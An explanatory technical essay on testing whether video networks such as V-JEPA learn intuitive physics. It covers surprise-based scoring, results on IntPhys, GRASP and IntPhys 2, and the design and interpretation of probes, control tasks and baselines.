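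min(scores of possible clips) > max(scores of impossible clips)

If the scores are random, any two of the four clips are equally likely to have the two highest scores. There are 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6 ways to choose two clips from four, and only one is right, so chance is 1/6. The example fails because the impossible clip with 0.7 outscores the possible clip with 0.6, although each possible clip outscores its own partner. Riochet and colleagues grade whole sets more leniently, by comparing the total score of the possible clips with that of the impossible ones. Chance is then 50%, and the example passes by 1.5 to 0.9.

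Pair consistency has a chance level of 25% only if the network guesses separately for each clip, since ½ × ½ = ¼. Real networks rarely behave like that. A network that computes almost the same features for both clips will usually give both the same answer. One of the two answers is then right and the other wrong. Per-clip accuracy is a respectable-looking 50%, while pair consistency is zero. More generally, if a network answers both clips alike in a fraction q of the pairs and guesses which is which in the rest, then

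pair consistency = (1 − q) / 2

This is the familiar 25% when q is one half, and 5% when q is 0.9. A score of 5% is therefore more likely to mean that the network cannot tell the two videos apart than that it has physics backwards. A network that always gives the two videos opposite answers, but chooses at random which gets which, scores 50%. A pair consistency of 45% is above the 25% expected from independent guessing but below this 50%, so it helps to know how often the answers differed.

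### Prediction error as surprise

A network that predicts hidden parts of a video can produce a plausibility score without any further training. Researchers show it the start of a clip, have it predict what follows, and measure the prediction error. They call this error the network's surprise, by analogy with the infant experiments, though it is only a distance between two lists of numbers.

Garrido and colleagues applied this to V-JEPA. In the formula below, f is its encoder, g is the slowly updated copy that supplies the target features, and p is the predictor that estimates those features from the output of f. In training, the part to predict is a set of large blocks that stay hidden for the whole length of the clip. For the test, it is simply the future. The network sees C frames starting at time t and predicts the features of the next M:

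S(t) = ‖ p( f(V from t to t+C) ) − g( V from t to t+C+M ) ‖₁

V is the video, and the program keeps only the outputs of g for the last M frames. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual features. The program then moves the window two frames along and repeats the calculation. On IntPhys, a window held 16 frames at 7.5 frames a second, or about two seconds of video.

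That gives one value of S for each window, and the researchers combined these values by taking either the average or the maximum. The average works well for comparing paired clips. If two clips are identical up to the impossible event, their windows before it give identical values, which cancel when one average is subtracted from the other, so the difference comes from the event and its aftermath. Nothing cancels when a clip has no partner, and a busy scene has a high average even when everything in it is normal. The maximum uses only the worst prediction and depends less on how busy the scene is.

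The difference is clear in the full IntPhys test set, which has 3,600 clips for each property. On permanence, comparing average surprise within a pair identified the wrong clip as impossible only 0.28% of the time. But ranking single clips by average surprise put an impossible clip and a possible one in the wrong order 38.3% of the time, compared with 19.2% for maximum surprise and 24.0% for people.

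For each property, Garrido and colleagues tried several context lengths C and reported the best result. They argue that nothing tells a network in advance what a test requires, and that the question is whether the network has the necessary information at all. This is defensible, but taking the best of several noisy results raises the score even of a network that has learned nothing. They therefore applied the same procedure to untrained networks with random weights. When they also tried one fixed context length for all properties, V-JEPA's scores fell somewhat but stayed well above chance.

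### Which violations V-JEPA detected

The largest V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98% of IntPhys pairs, 66% of GRASP pairs and 62% of InfLevel pairs. It was trained on ordinary filmed video that included none of these clips, so the IntPhys result is evidence that what it learned from people cooking and playing basketball carried over to computer-generated blocks and screens.

To break the results down by property, Garrido and colleagues trained five copies of a somewhat smaller V-JEPA on HowTo100M, a collection of instructional videos, and compared them with 20 untrained networks. The table gives average pairwise accuracy for the properties where the difference was statistically significant.

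| Test | Property | V-JEPA (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel | Permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

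Garrido and colleagues found no significant gain for colour constancy, solidity or collision on GRASP, or for gravity or solidity on InfLevel. V-JEPA thus did best on tests of whether an object persists unchanged and worst on tests of how two objects interact. They suggest that contact between objects may be too rare in the training videos, or too brief to be captured in the few frames per second that the network receives. InfLevel's gravity and solidity clips also require the network to remember the introduction, which falls outside V-JEPA's short window.

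Untrained networks have no knowledge of objects, so on a perfectly matched test they should score 50%, plus a small lift from choosing the best setting. They score close to that on IntPhys, but on GRASP support they averaged 58.4%, with a wide spread between networks, so something in those clips gives the answer away without any physics. GRASP's clips are meant to be judged one at a time and are not matched as strictly. V-JEPA's 98.1% is still far higher, but the fair baseline is 58.4%, not 50%.

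VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only marginally better than untrained networks on the three tests, and so did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Garrido and colleagues conclude from this that predicting in a learned feature space is what matters. The comparison with the language models is loose because they have no prediction error to measure. Instead, the researchers showed them both clips and asked which one was impossible. Gemini refused to choose in 10 to 15% of cases, for instance by replying that both videos were plausible, and the researchers counted each refusal as an error.

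A later result complicates the comparison with pixel prediction too. Bordes and colleagues tested Cosmos, a video generator that predicts the latents of coming frames and then decodes them into pixels. It scored about 85% on the original IntPhys when they measured its error on the latents, but no better than chance when they measured the error of the same predictions decoded into pixels. In pixels, errors in texture and lighting may outweigh the error from a missing ball. VideoMAEv2's low score may also be partly due to measuring error in pixels, but it predicts only pixels, so its surprise can't show whether this is the case.

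Garrido and colleagues also tested a network with only 115 million weights, which still scored over 85% on IntPhys. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks during training lowered the score by about 5 points, compared with about 20 on ordinary video classification. The choice of training videos mattered more. V-JEPA performed almost at chance when trained only on Something-Something, a dataset designed to teach physical common sense. The dataset's size alone doesn't explain this. Its roughly 200,000 four-second clips total more than 200 hours, and a V-JEPA trained on just 128 hours of HowTo100M stayed above 70% on every IntPhys property. Perhaps four-second clips of one action show too few objects going out of view and coming back, but the researchers did not test that.

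The researchers present their V-JEPA results as a challenge to the core knowledge hypothesis, the view that humans are born with, or develop very early, specialised systems for reasoning about objects. V-JEPA has no such system built in, so a general learning method can evidently acquire some of this knowledge without one. The network's success after training on years of footage shows only that such learning is possible, not that infants learn this way.

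### Longer clips and moving cameras

Most of this success disappeared on IntPhys 2. The table shows the results Bordes and colleagues report next to scores on the original test. The researchers measured the first four networks' surprise over pairs of clips, and had the language models and people judge single clips, so chance is 50% throughout.

| | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | IntPhys 2, unreleased answers (%) |
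|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | not given | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | not given | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA 2, a larger successor to V-JEPA, has the best score among the networks, but it is unclear how much this means. Results on the main set are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. The last column avoids this selection because Bordes and colleagues ran each network on those clips only once, with settings they had already chosen. On those clips, V-JEPA 2 got 97 of 172 pairs right. Random guessing would average 86, with a standard deviation of about 6.6, and would do at least this well roughly one time in eighteen. The result is therefore consistent with a weak effect or no effect.

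Smaller groups of clips give more extreme scores, such as 75% for V-JEPA 2 on continuity with a moving camera. In the same breakdown, Cosmos scores 41% on permanence with a moving camera, in its best run. That below-chance score is more likely to be noise than a sign that Cosmos has object permanence backwards, so the 75% should be treated with caution too.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results for the language models in particular don't show what current ones can do. The language models' scores could also change considerably when the prompt asked for a 1 or a 0 instead of "yes or no", and most of them did worse when given more frames.

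To find out why V-JEPA dropped from 98% to near chance, Bordes and colleagues plotted its surprise during one simple scene in which a ball goes behind an obstruction. Surprise fell while only the obstruction was moving, and rose when the ball came into view and sped up. When the ball should have reappeared, surprise was no higher in the clips where it had vanished than in those where it came back. To tell these clips apart, the network would have had to use information from almost 200 frames earlier. Feeding it only every tenth frame stretched its context to cover that gap, but did not help.

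V-JEPA probably fails this test because its memory is too short, and it may still expect hidden objects to persist. Its best setting covered less than three seconds of video, and most IntPhys 2 clips hide the object for too long to fit in that window. A person who looked away would also fail the test, even if they understood object permanence. Still, an expectation that hidden objects persist is of little use if it lapses after three seconds. Probes trained on IntPhys 2 clips recover more than surprise does, though a probe can learn from the answers it trains on.

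### What else raises surprise

Surprise is useful evidence because it is the error in the network's own predictions. Nobody labels clips "possible" or "impossible" for the network, or trains a classifier that might learn the rule from the test clips. So when surprise reliably separates the clips, the expectation behind it must have affected what the network predicted. Decoding from the activations whether an object is supported would not show that this information affects the network's predictions.

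A predictor's error also rises at possible events that are hard to predict, such as a ball rolling in from outside the frame. Garrido and colleagues saw spikes of surprise at such entrances and filtered them out on IntPhys by taking, for each starting frame, the lowest surprise over all context lengths. Punzo and colleagues warn that success on video benchmarks may reflect "generic motion sensitivity" or dataset biases. The worry is reasonable, since the surprise curve on IntPhys 2 tracked the ball's movement but not its disappearance.

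V-JEPA could not remember the introductory clips in InfLevel, so Garrido and colleagues relabeled the videos as if every cup had a bottom, which made those clips unnecessary. Accuracy rose sharply for V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2, but also for untrained networks. In the possible clip, an object drops into a cup and nothing more happens. In the impossible clip, it falls through and bounces on the table, which is harder for any network to predict, whether or not it has learned that cups hold things. The researchers therefore treat the gain with suspicion.

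Sets of four clips deal with much of this problem, and a little algebra shows how. Take the ball and the brick, and suppose that the surprise for a clip is the sum of a part a that depends on the setting (brick or no brick), a part b that depends on the outcome (straight on or change of course), and an extra part c if the combination is impossible. Each setting and each outcome appears once among the possible clips and once among the impossible ones, so

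(total for impossible clips) − (total for possible clips) = 2c

Both a and b drop out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any change of course adds 3 to the surprise, impossibility adds 1, and everything else adds nothing. With the brick there, the impossible clip scores 1 and the possible clip 3, so a pairwise comparison picks the wrong one. Without the brick, the impossible clip scores 4 and the possible clip 0. Pairwise accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as for a network with no expectation at all, but the expectation is visible in the totals, which are 5 for the impossible clips and 3 for the possible ones. This makes the lenient rule of Riochet and colleagues, which adds up the scores of a set, better suited to surprise than pairwise accuracy or the strict rule, which this network would also fail. Bordes and colleagues do not report such totals for IntPhys 2, and they would be worth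 computing before concluding that the networks have no expectations about bricks.

Even c does not measure physics alone. A ball passing through a brick is half sunk in it for a few frames, which looks odd even in a still picture. More generally, c measures how unusual a combination is given the network's training data, and every impossible event is unusual. To separate impossibility from rarity, one would add clips of events that are just as rare but possible, such as a ball deflected by a pane of clean glass that is visible only from a reflection a second earlier. If surprise were as high for the glass as for a ball that turns in mid-air for no reason, the network would be responding to rarity.

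Sensitivity to movement can't explain all of these results. When a test of support shows an object hanging in the air after someone pushes it off a platform, the impossible clip contains less movement than the possible one. A predictor whose error grew with the amount of movement would pick the wrong clip, yet V-JEPA picked the right one in 98.1% of the support pairs in GRASP. It very likely predicted that the object would fall, unless the flaw that raised the untrained networks' accuracy to 58.4% helped a trained one far more. Surprise cannot show how V-JEPA encodes that prediction, because it combines the errors of all the features into one number.

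## How a probe is trained and what its accuracy can show

Researchers train a probe on a network's activations to test whether those activations carry information about something specific, such as whether something is supporting a cup. Training the probe is easy, but the result is harder to interpret because a high score can come from what the network learned, what the probe learned, or a careless split of the clips into training and test sets.

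### From clips to a score

The researcher first freezes the network, runs every clip through it once and saves the activations at the chosen layer. Punzo and colleagues used four layers per network, at roughly 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its depth, which let them compare a 24-layer network with a 40-layer one.

Each layer of the 24-layer V-JEPA produces about 1.6 million numbers per clip. The network receives 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts them into blocks 16 pixels wide and two frames long, which gives 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 tokens of 1,024 numbers each. Researchers usually shrink this by pooling, which averages over the tokens and leaves 1,024 features. If the cup covers 16 tokens, they contribute only about 1% of the average. Pooling loses less information about the cup than that figure suggests, because attention has already moved information between tokens, and some of what the network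 computed about the cup may be in the others. Researchers can also keep all the tokens and use a probe that accepts a sequence.

Next, the researcher divides the clips into a training set for fitting the probe's weights, a validation set for choosing settings such as when to stop training, and a test set for scoring the probe. Punzo and colleagues took 604 clips from the main set of IntPhys 2 for training and 204 each for validation and testing. Each layer needs its own probe because the network may encode the same property differently at layer 6 than at layer 12.

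The simplest probe is linear. To choose between "supported" and "unsupported", it takes a weighted sum of the features h and converts it into a probability:

p(supported) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of −log p(correct label). With more classes, each class k has its own weights:

p(k) = exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) / Σₘ exp(wₘ·h + bₘ)

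Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has only two features and that training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A cup on a table has the features (1.2, 0.4), so its sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability of "supported" is 0.82. A cup past the edge has the features (0.3, 0.9), so its sum is −0.8 and the probability is 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies both cups correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. Its average loss is 0.29.

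For a quantity such as the speed of a falling cup, the probe outputs the weighted sum itself, ẑ = w·h + b, and training reduces the squared error. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² / Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²

where z̄ is the average of the true values. If four test cups fall at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second and the probe outputs 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4, the squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared distances from the average to 5, so R² is 0.9. Always answering 2.5 would score 0. A probe that gave the four speeds in reverse order would score −3, so a negative R² on held-out clips is no mistake in the arithmetic. The same errors also cost more when the true speeds lie closer together.

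A multilayer probe puts one or more hidden layers before the output:

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, g is a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax is the conversion into probabilities used above for several classes. The hidden layer lets the probe combine features. Let c be 0 if the cup is in the left half of the picture and 1 if it is in the right half, let t be the same for the table, and suppose that the cup has support only when the two match. With c and t as its features, no linear probe can get more than three of the four combinations right. Two hidden units are enough to get all of them, because

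max(0, c − t) + max(0, t − c)

is 0 when the positions match and 1 when they don't.

An attentive probe keeps the tokens and applies attention to them with its own learned query, so it can concentrate on the tokens around the cup. Punzo and colleagues trained a version with an additional attention layer before this step, where tokens from different frames can exchange information. It takes much more compute than a linear probe. On the clips from Minimal Video Pairs, searching for good settings at four layers of the largest V-JEPA 2.1 took about 86 hours on a graphics processor, while the linear probes took less than half an hour on an ordinary computing node.

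### Fitting any labels at all

With 604 training clips and 1,024 features, a linear probe can generally reach 100% on the training clips whatever their labels are. To give every clip a score yᵢ of +1 or −1, the weights must satisfy

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ, for i = 1 to 604

These are 604 equations with 1,025 unknowns. As long as no clip's features are an exact weighted combination of the others', a solution exists for every assignment of labels, even a random one. Accuracy on the training clips is therefore not evidence of what the features encode.

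A penalty on large weights helps, but in tests built from matched clips it can also make the violation being tested harder to detect. If two clips with opposite labels have features that differ only by a small δ, the equations require w·δ = 2, so w must have a length of at least 2/‖δ‖. The penalty discourages such large weights whether δ comes from noise or from the violation.

Held-out clips also have to be independent of the training clips. If overlapping stretches of one video land in both sets, a probe can recognize the video and repeat its label, which raises the score. Splitting a minimal pair across the sets may instead lower the score, because a probe that has memorized one video will tend to give its near-identical partner the same label, which is always wrong. Punzo and colleagues kept the four clips of each IntPhys 2 scene in the same set, which scene-level accuracy requires anyway.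 For Minimal Video Pairs, they checked that no pair, video or source event appeared in two sets. Keeping the IntPhys 2 scenes whole leaves 51 for testing, so each scene accounts for about two percentage points of scene-level accuracy.

Reporting only the best layer can also inflate a probe's score. A probe that guesses at random on 204 clips averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The best of four such scores averages about 54%, and the best of 40 about 58%. Punzo and colleagues had 40 combinations to choose from for the video generator LTX-Video, with four depths and ten noise levels. Scores from neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on the validation clips and using the test clips only for that layer. Punzo and colleagues tuned each probe's settings on validation clips,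 but they report the best layer for each network without stating which clips they used to choose it.

### Information can only be lost

If a probe scores 60% at an early layer and 80% at a late one, it is tempting to conclude that the network has gained information about support along the way. That is impossible. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, and a calculation can't add information about the scene that its input lacked:

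I(Z; pixels) ≥ I(Z; h₁) ≥ I(Z; h₂) ≥ …

By the data-processing inequality, a layer's activations cannot contain more information about a property, such as support, than the previous layer's activations or the input pixels do. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies this inequality to networks that process text. Such a network almost certainly computes different activations for every sentence, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them. The activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and no probe is needed to establish this. A video network's activations may contain less information than the pixels if the network skips frames or averages tokens.

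The rise from 60% to 80% means that the information has become easier to extract, for that kind of probe and that number of clips. Telling from the pixels whether a cup has support takes a complicated comparison of shapes and positions. A network that has reduced this comparison to one weighted sum has already done most of the computation needed to detect support. Later layers also begin with weighted sums, so they could use the result directly, and activation edits can test whether they do.

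Pimentel and colleagues found the same dependence on how easily information can be extracted in their own experiments. They compared BERT, a language network, with simpler features that are the same for a word wherever it occurs. BERT's features must contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech, because one could in principle recover the word from them. Yet the estimates of that information were lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of learning the relevant functions from limited data. Any real probe has that problem, so its score reflects both how much information is present and how hard it is to extract.

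### When the probe does the work

A network might encode the cup's position and the table's position separately and never compare them. The multilayer probe described above would still predict support perfectly, because its two hidden units make the comparison. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes this as the worry that larger probes may "learn the task" themselves. The same worry applies to an attentive probe trained on thousands of labeled clips, since it is itself a small video network.

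In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring how much a probe can do on its own. They tested probes on ELMo, an older language network. The real task was to label each word as one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Because grammar doesn't help predict these labels, the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

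| Probe | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised the real score by a tenth of a point and the control score by more than twenty points, so it mostly added the ability to memorize. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, as did using fewer training sentences. Dropout, a common remedy that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

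Control tasks need some adapting for video. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build them for anything larger. The random labels must belong to something that recurs in both training and test clips. One could randomly assign a label to each kind of object, so that every ball counts as "supported" and every cup as "unsupported", whether or not anything is holding it up. With only six kinds of object, though, even a weak probe could memorize the labels, so the control would be a poor test of the probe's capacity. A control based on hundreds of different rooms or objects would be more informative.

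A recent example from language networks shows how to choose the recurring feature for a control. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) use a model's internal state at one point in its written reasoning to predict whether transplanting that state will succeed. Transplants succeed more often early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives each position a fixed random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position helps the probe predict them. For video, the time at which an object disappears could serve as the recurring feature.

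Randomizing each clip's label separately is a different test from a control task. Punzo and colleagues shuffled the training labels within each scene or pair and retrained their attentive probes, and the scores fell to around chance. They take this as evidence that the original scores did not come from the probe's capacity alone. But these shuffled labels contain nothing that carries over to new clips, so even a probe powerful enough to work out support from raw pixels would fail. The result confirms that the scoring works properly when there is nothing to learn. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, but doesn't mention that the labels must follow something that recurs across inputs.

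Hewitt and Liang's version assumes that success on the control task is due to the probe alone, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes. Hewitt and Liang's own figures support the objection. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control labels with ELMo's first layer, 65.2% with its second, and 75.7% with a version of ELMo whose upper layers had random weights. Control accuracy evidently also depends on how easily the probe can identify the word from the features. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the probe is strong or that the features make memorizing easy.

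### Code length and baselines

Instead of limiting the probe, one can count how much it has to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the features. In their "online" version, the sender transmits a first block of labels at full price. Both sides train the same probe on it, and the sender uses that probe's probabilities to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue:

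L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i+1 | features)

K is the number of classes, t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ comes from the probe trained on blocks 1 to i. Labels that the probe predicts correctly and confidently take few bits to encode, so the code is short if the probe can learn the rule from a few examples.

Without a probe, encoding the labels of the 604 IntPhys 2 training clips would take 604 bits, one per label. If the clips are split into blocks of 76, 76, 152 and 300, and the labels in the last three blocks need only 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 bits each with a probe, the total is 76 + 68.4 + 106.4 + 120, or about 371 bits. With features from another network, those three blocks might need 1, 0.95 and 0.8 bits per label, for a total of about 536 bits, even if both probes were equally accurate after training on all 604 clips.

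Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's two tasks. With ELMo's first layer and a probe with two hidden layers, accuracy was 97.5% on the real labels and 91.9% on the control labels. The code lengths differed much more, at 96,000 bits for the real labels and 515,000 bits for the control labels. With the layer below, accuracy was higher on the control labels than on the real ones, but the code for the control labels was still much longer.

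A short code shows only that the labels follow some regularity that is easy to learn from the features, and that regularity may be a shortcut. If the impossible clips were all slightly darker, a probe could learn to distinguish them from the possible ones with a handful of examples, and the code would be very short.

Baselines help show how much of the score the probe would have reached without the network's training. The most useful one is an untrained network, as in the tests of surprise. Random layers mix their inputs in hundreds of ways, and a linear probe can often find some mixtures that help. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the linear probe reached 97.2% on ELMo's trained first layer and 96.3% on a version of ELMo with untrained upper layers, so the high score alone did not show that training had helped much.

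The raw-input baseline is a probe trained on the pixels. Sixteen colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels contain about 2.4 million numbers, so a linear probe trained on 604 clips will probably do badly on them however simple the rule is. A small video network trained from scratch on the same clips would be a fairer baseline. A probe trained on something trivial, such as the average change from one frame to the next, would also be useful. If it does nearly as well as a probe trained on V-JEPA's features, the test can be solved with a shortcut.

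### Whether to prefer simple probes

Pimentel and colleagues reject the usual advice to keep probes simple. A probe's held-out loss, in bits, gives a lower limit on the information in the activations:

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

If the two-feature probe above kept its loss at 0.29 (0.41 bits) on a large test set where half the cups had support, the activations would have to contain at least 0.59 bits of information about support. A better probe raises this minimum, so anyone measuring that information should use the best probe available. On this view, saying that a probe learns the task is the same as saying that the activations contain the answer.

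The argument by Pimentel and colleagues is correct, but the question it addresses is of little interest here. A perfect probe on V-JEPA's activations would measure how much the clip shows about support, and we can find that out by watching the clip. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for language and suggest studying "ease of extraction" instead, but they do not define it.

The case for simple probes is often overstated as well. A linear probe can find features the network doesn't use, contrary to the belief, described by Belinkov, that only more complex probes have this problem. A network could well represent physical support in a form that no single weighted sum picks out, and a linear probe would then miss it. Belinkov concludes that probes are poor evidence for absolute claims about a network but can support relative ones, such as that a property is easier to extract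 from one layer than from another.

I think the right probe depends on the claim. Evidence that training has organized information about support should come from a weak probe that does better on the trained network than on an untrained one. The failure of a linear probe does little to show that the information is missing, because an attentive probe trained on plenty of clips would have to fail too.

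Pimentel and colleagues also offer an alternative to control tasks, which is to subtract the information in a cruder version of the features:

gain = I(Z; h) − I(Z; c(h))

The function c removes whatever the researcher considers trivial. In their work it kept only which word was present. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the features in this way is equivalent to controlling the labels, if the control is random. For video, a natural but crude choice of c would keep only what a single frame shows. The gain would then measure what the other frames add.

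### Looking without a label

A probe can only find properties that someone has labelled. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) instead look for groups in the activations. For each clip, their program joins neighbouring tokens with similar features into about a dozen connected regions of space and time. It averages the features in each region and then groups similar regions across 30 videos. Each group is a "concept", which might consist of the regions around a moving hand in all 30 videos.

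To rank the concepts, the program sets the activations in their regions to zero and measures how much the network's performance drops. This is an activation edit. Removing one concept at a time had little effect, because transformers tend to have spare copies of the same information. The program therefore removes large random sets of concepts, thousands of times over, and computes

sᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ (P₀ − Pₖ), over the rounds k in which concept i was removed

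K is the number of rounds, P₀ is the intact network's performance, and Pₖ is its performance in round k. To test the ranking, Kowal and colleagues took a VideoMAE trained to name actions and removed the third of its attention heads (parallel units within the attention layers) that ranked lowest for six classes of spills. Accuracy on those classes rose from 37.1% to 41.4%.

For the class "dropping something into something", this network's top concept covered the object until its release, then both the object and the container. The second concept was ring-shaped and covered the container but not the object. Similar container concepts appeared in a VideoMAE trained only to reconstruct hidden pixels. Kowal and colleagues ask whether large-scale training on video might produce intuitive physics.

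The program outputs regions, however, and people have to name them. A ring around the place where an object lands could be a container, a round dark opening, or the area around the hand. All three would look the same in most clips of people dropping things into cups. Telling them apart would require new clips in which they don't all occur together, such as clips of a cup that nothing falls into and of a dark ring painted on a table. Someone would have to label those clips, which would make the work much like probing.

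Kowal and colleagues could check the concepts' names only where they knew what to expect. They could do this for TCOW, a network trained to track objects that go out of sight, because its computer-generated videos come with the exact outline of every object. The concept that best matched the containers overlapped with them by 73.8%, compared with 78.2% for the network's own output. For the tracked object, the figures were 19.2% and 36.8%. Random crops of the video, grouped in the same way, reached 43.3% for containers and 3.0% for the tracked object, so the concepts' overlap is not just chance.

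The evidence that different networks share concepts is weaker than it first appears. Kowal and colleagues kept only matched sets of concepts that overlapped by more than 15%, so the average overlap had to be above 15%. The 40 sets they kept, from four networks, overlapped by 17.1% on average, compared with 0.6% for all possible sets.

The method also finds objects more readily than relations between them. Its regions are compact and connected, and Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that it has trouble with concepts that are not confined to one place. Whether a table supports a cup depends on both objects, and a network could encode that relation in tokens scattered across the picture, which the method would not group into a single concept.

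## Comparing encoders, probes and controls on the same videos

A probe needs labeled clips, but it can be trained to detect a relation between objects or to classify a whole clip, for example as "possible" or "impossible". Punzo and colleagues trained probes to make that classification from the activations of six networks, using the same clips and controls for all of them. They also published enough detail for readers to check how reliable each result is.

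### Six networks and two sets of clips

The six networks are V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAE, VideoMAEv2 and the video generator LTX-Video. The main comparison uses the largest public version of each. LTX-Video has 13 billion weights, and the encoders have between 0.6 and 1.9 billion. The networks were also trained on different videos, so a difference in results between two of them may not come from the training method.

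At each of the four depths, the researchers trained a linear, a multilayer and an attentive probe, each three times with different random seeds. The seed sets the random parts of training, such as the probe's starting weights, so the three runs can differ even with the same network and clips.

The IntPhys 2 scores are scene-level accuracy on the 51 test scenes, where chance is 16.7%. The questions in Minimal Video Pairs are in words, but most of these networks accept only video, so the researchers turned the answers for the 4,943 selected pairs into labels. The scores for this benchmark are pair consistency on the 989 pairs they kept for testing.

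The table gives the average over three seeds at each network's best depth.

| Network | IntPhys 2, linear (%) | IntPhys 2, attentive (%) | Minimal pairs, linear (%) | Minimal pairs, attentive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
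| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

### Why the ranking depends on the probe

Switching from a linear probe to an attentive one moves LTX-Video from first to last on the minimal pairs, and VideoMAE from last to first on IntPhys 2. Unlike the linear probe, the attentive probe can combine features and has access to the separate tokens. The multilayer probe helps to separate the effects of these two differences, because it can combine features but works on the same averages as the linear probe.

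For V-JEPA on the minimal pairs, the score rises from 47.5% with the linear probe to 87.7% with the multilayer probe and 95.0% with the attentive probe. Most of the gain comes with the multilayer probe, so the averaged features already held most of the information, but not in a form that one weighted sum could extract. For VideoMAE on IntPhys 2, the score barely rises from 31.4% with the linear probe to 35.3% with the multilayer probe, then reaches 73.9% with the attentive probe, which reads the individual tokens. VideoMAE learns by reconstructing individual patches, so perhaps its tokens hold local detail that averaging blurs.

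The attentive probe itself may also account for much of the accuracy. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that its greater capacity makes the gains hard to attribute to its handling of time. They didn't probe an untrained network or raw pixels, so we can't tell how much VideoMAE's training contributed to the 73.9%. The same doubt applies to VideoMAEv2. Judged by its surprise, it performed close to chance on IntPhys 2, yet an attentive probe on its activations gets 58.8% of the scenes right. Either its activations contain information that its prediction error doesn't reveal, or the probe computed the answer from simpler features.

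The 95.0% on minimal pairs is also little evidence that the probe would work on new kinds of question. The researchers divided the pairs so that each kind appears in both training and testing. For example, 128 pairs ask about a rotating plank, and about 77 of those would have gone into the training set. A probe could therefore learn a separate rule for each kind, such as one for planks and another for stacked cubes. Training on the pairs from GRASP and testing on those from InfLevel would be much harder, and success would be better evidence of a general sense of what is possible.

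Accuracy depended more consistently on depth in the network than on the network's size. With V-JEPA 2 and the multilayer probe, accuracy on the minimal pairs was 51.6% a quarter of the way through the network and 86.3% at the end. On IntPhys 2, it rose from about 16%, which is chance, to 54.2% three quarters of the way through. Larger versions of the same network were not reliably more accurate than smaller ones.

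### Shuffled frames, repeated frames and random labels

Punzo and colleagues ran three controls, all with the first of their three seeds. In two of them they kept the trained probe and changed the test clips, either by putting the frames in random order or by repeating one randomly chosen frame for the length of the clip. These are the resulting scores for the attentive probes, in percent:

| Network | IntPhys 2, intact | Shuffled | One frame | Minimal pairs, intact | Shuffled | One frame |
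|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 66.7 | 39.2 | 15.7 | 95.0 | 72.1 | 10.6 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 78.4 | 54.9 | 17.6 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 21.5 |
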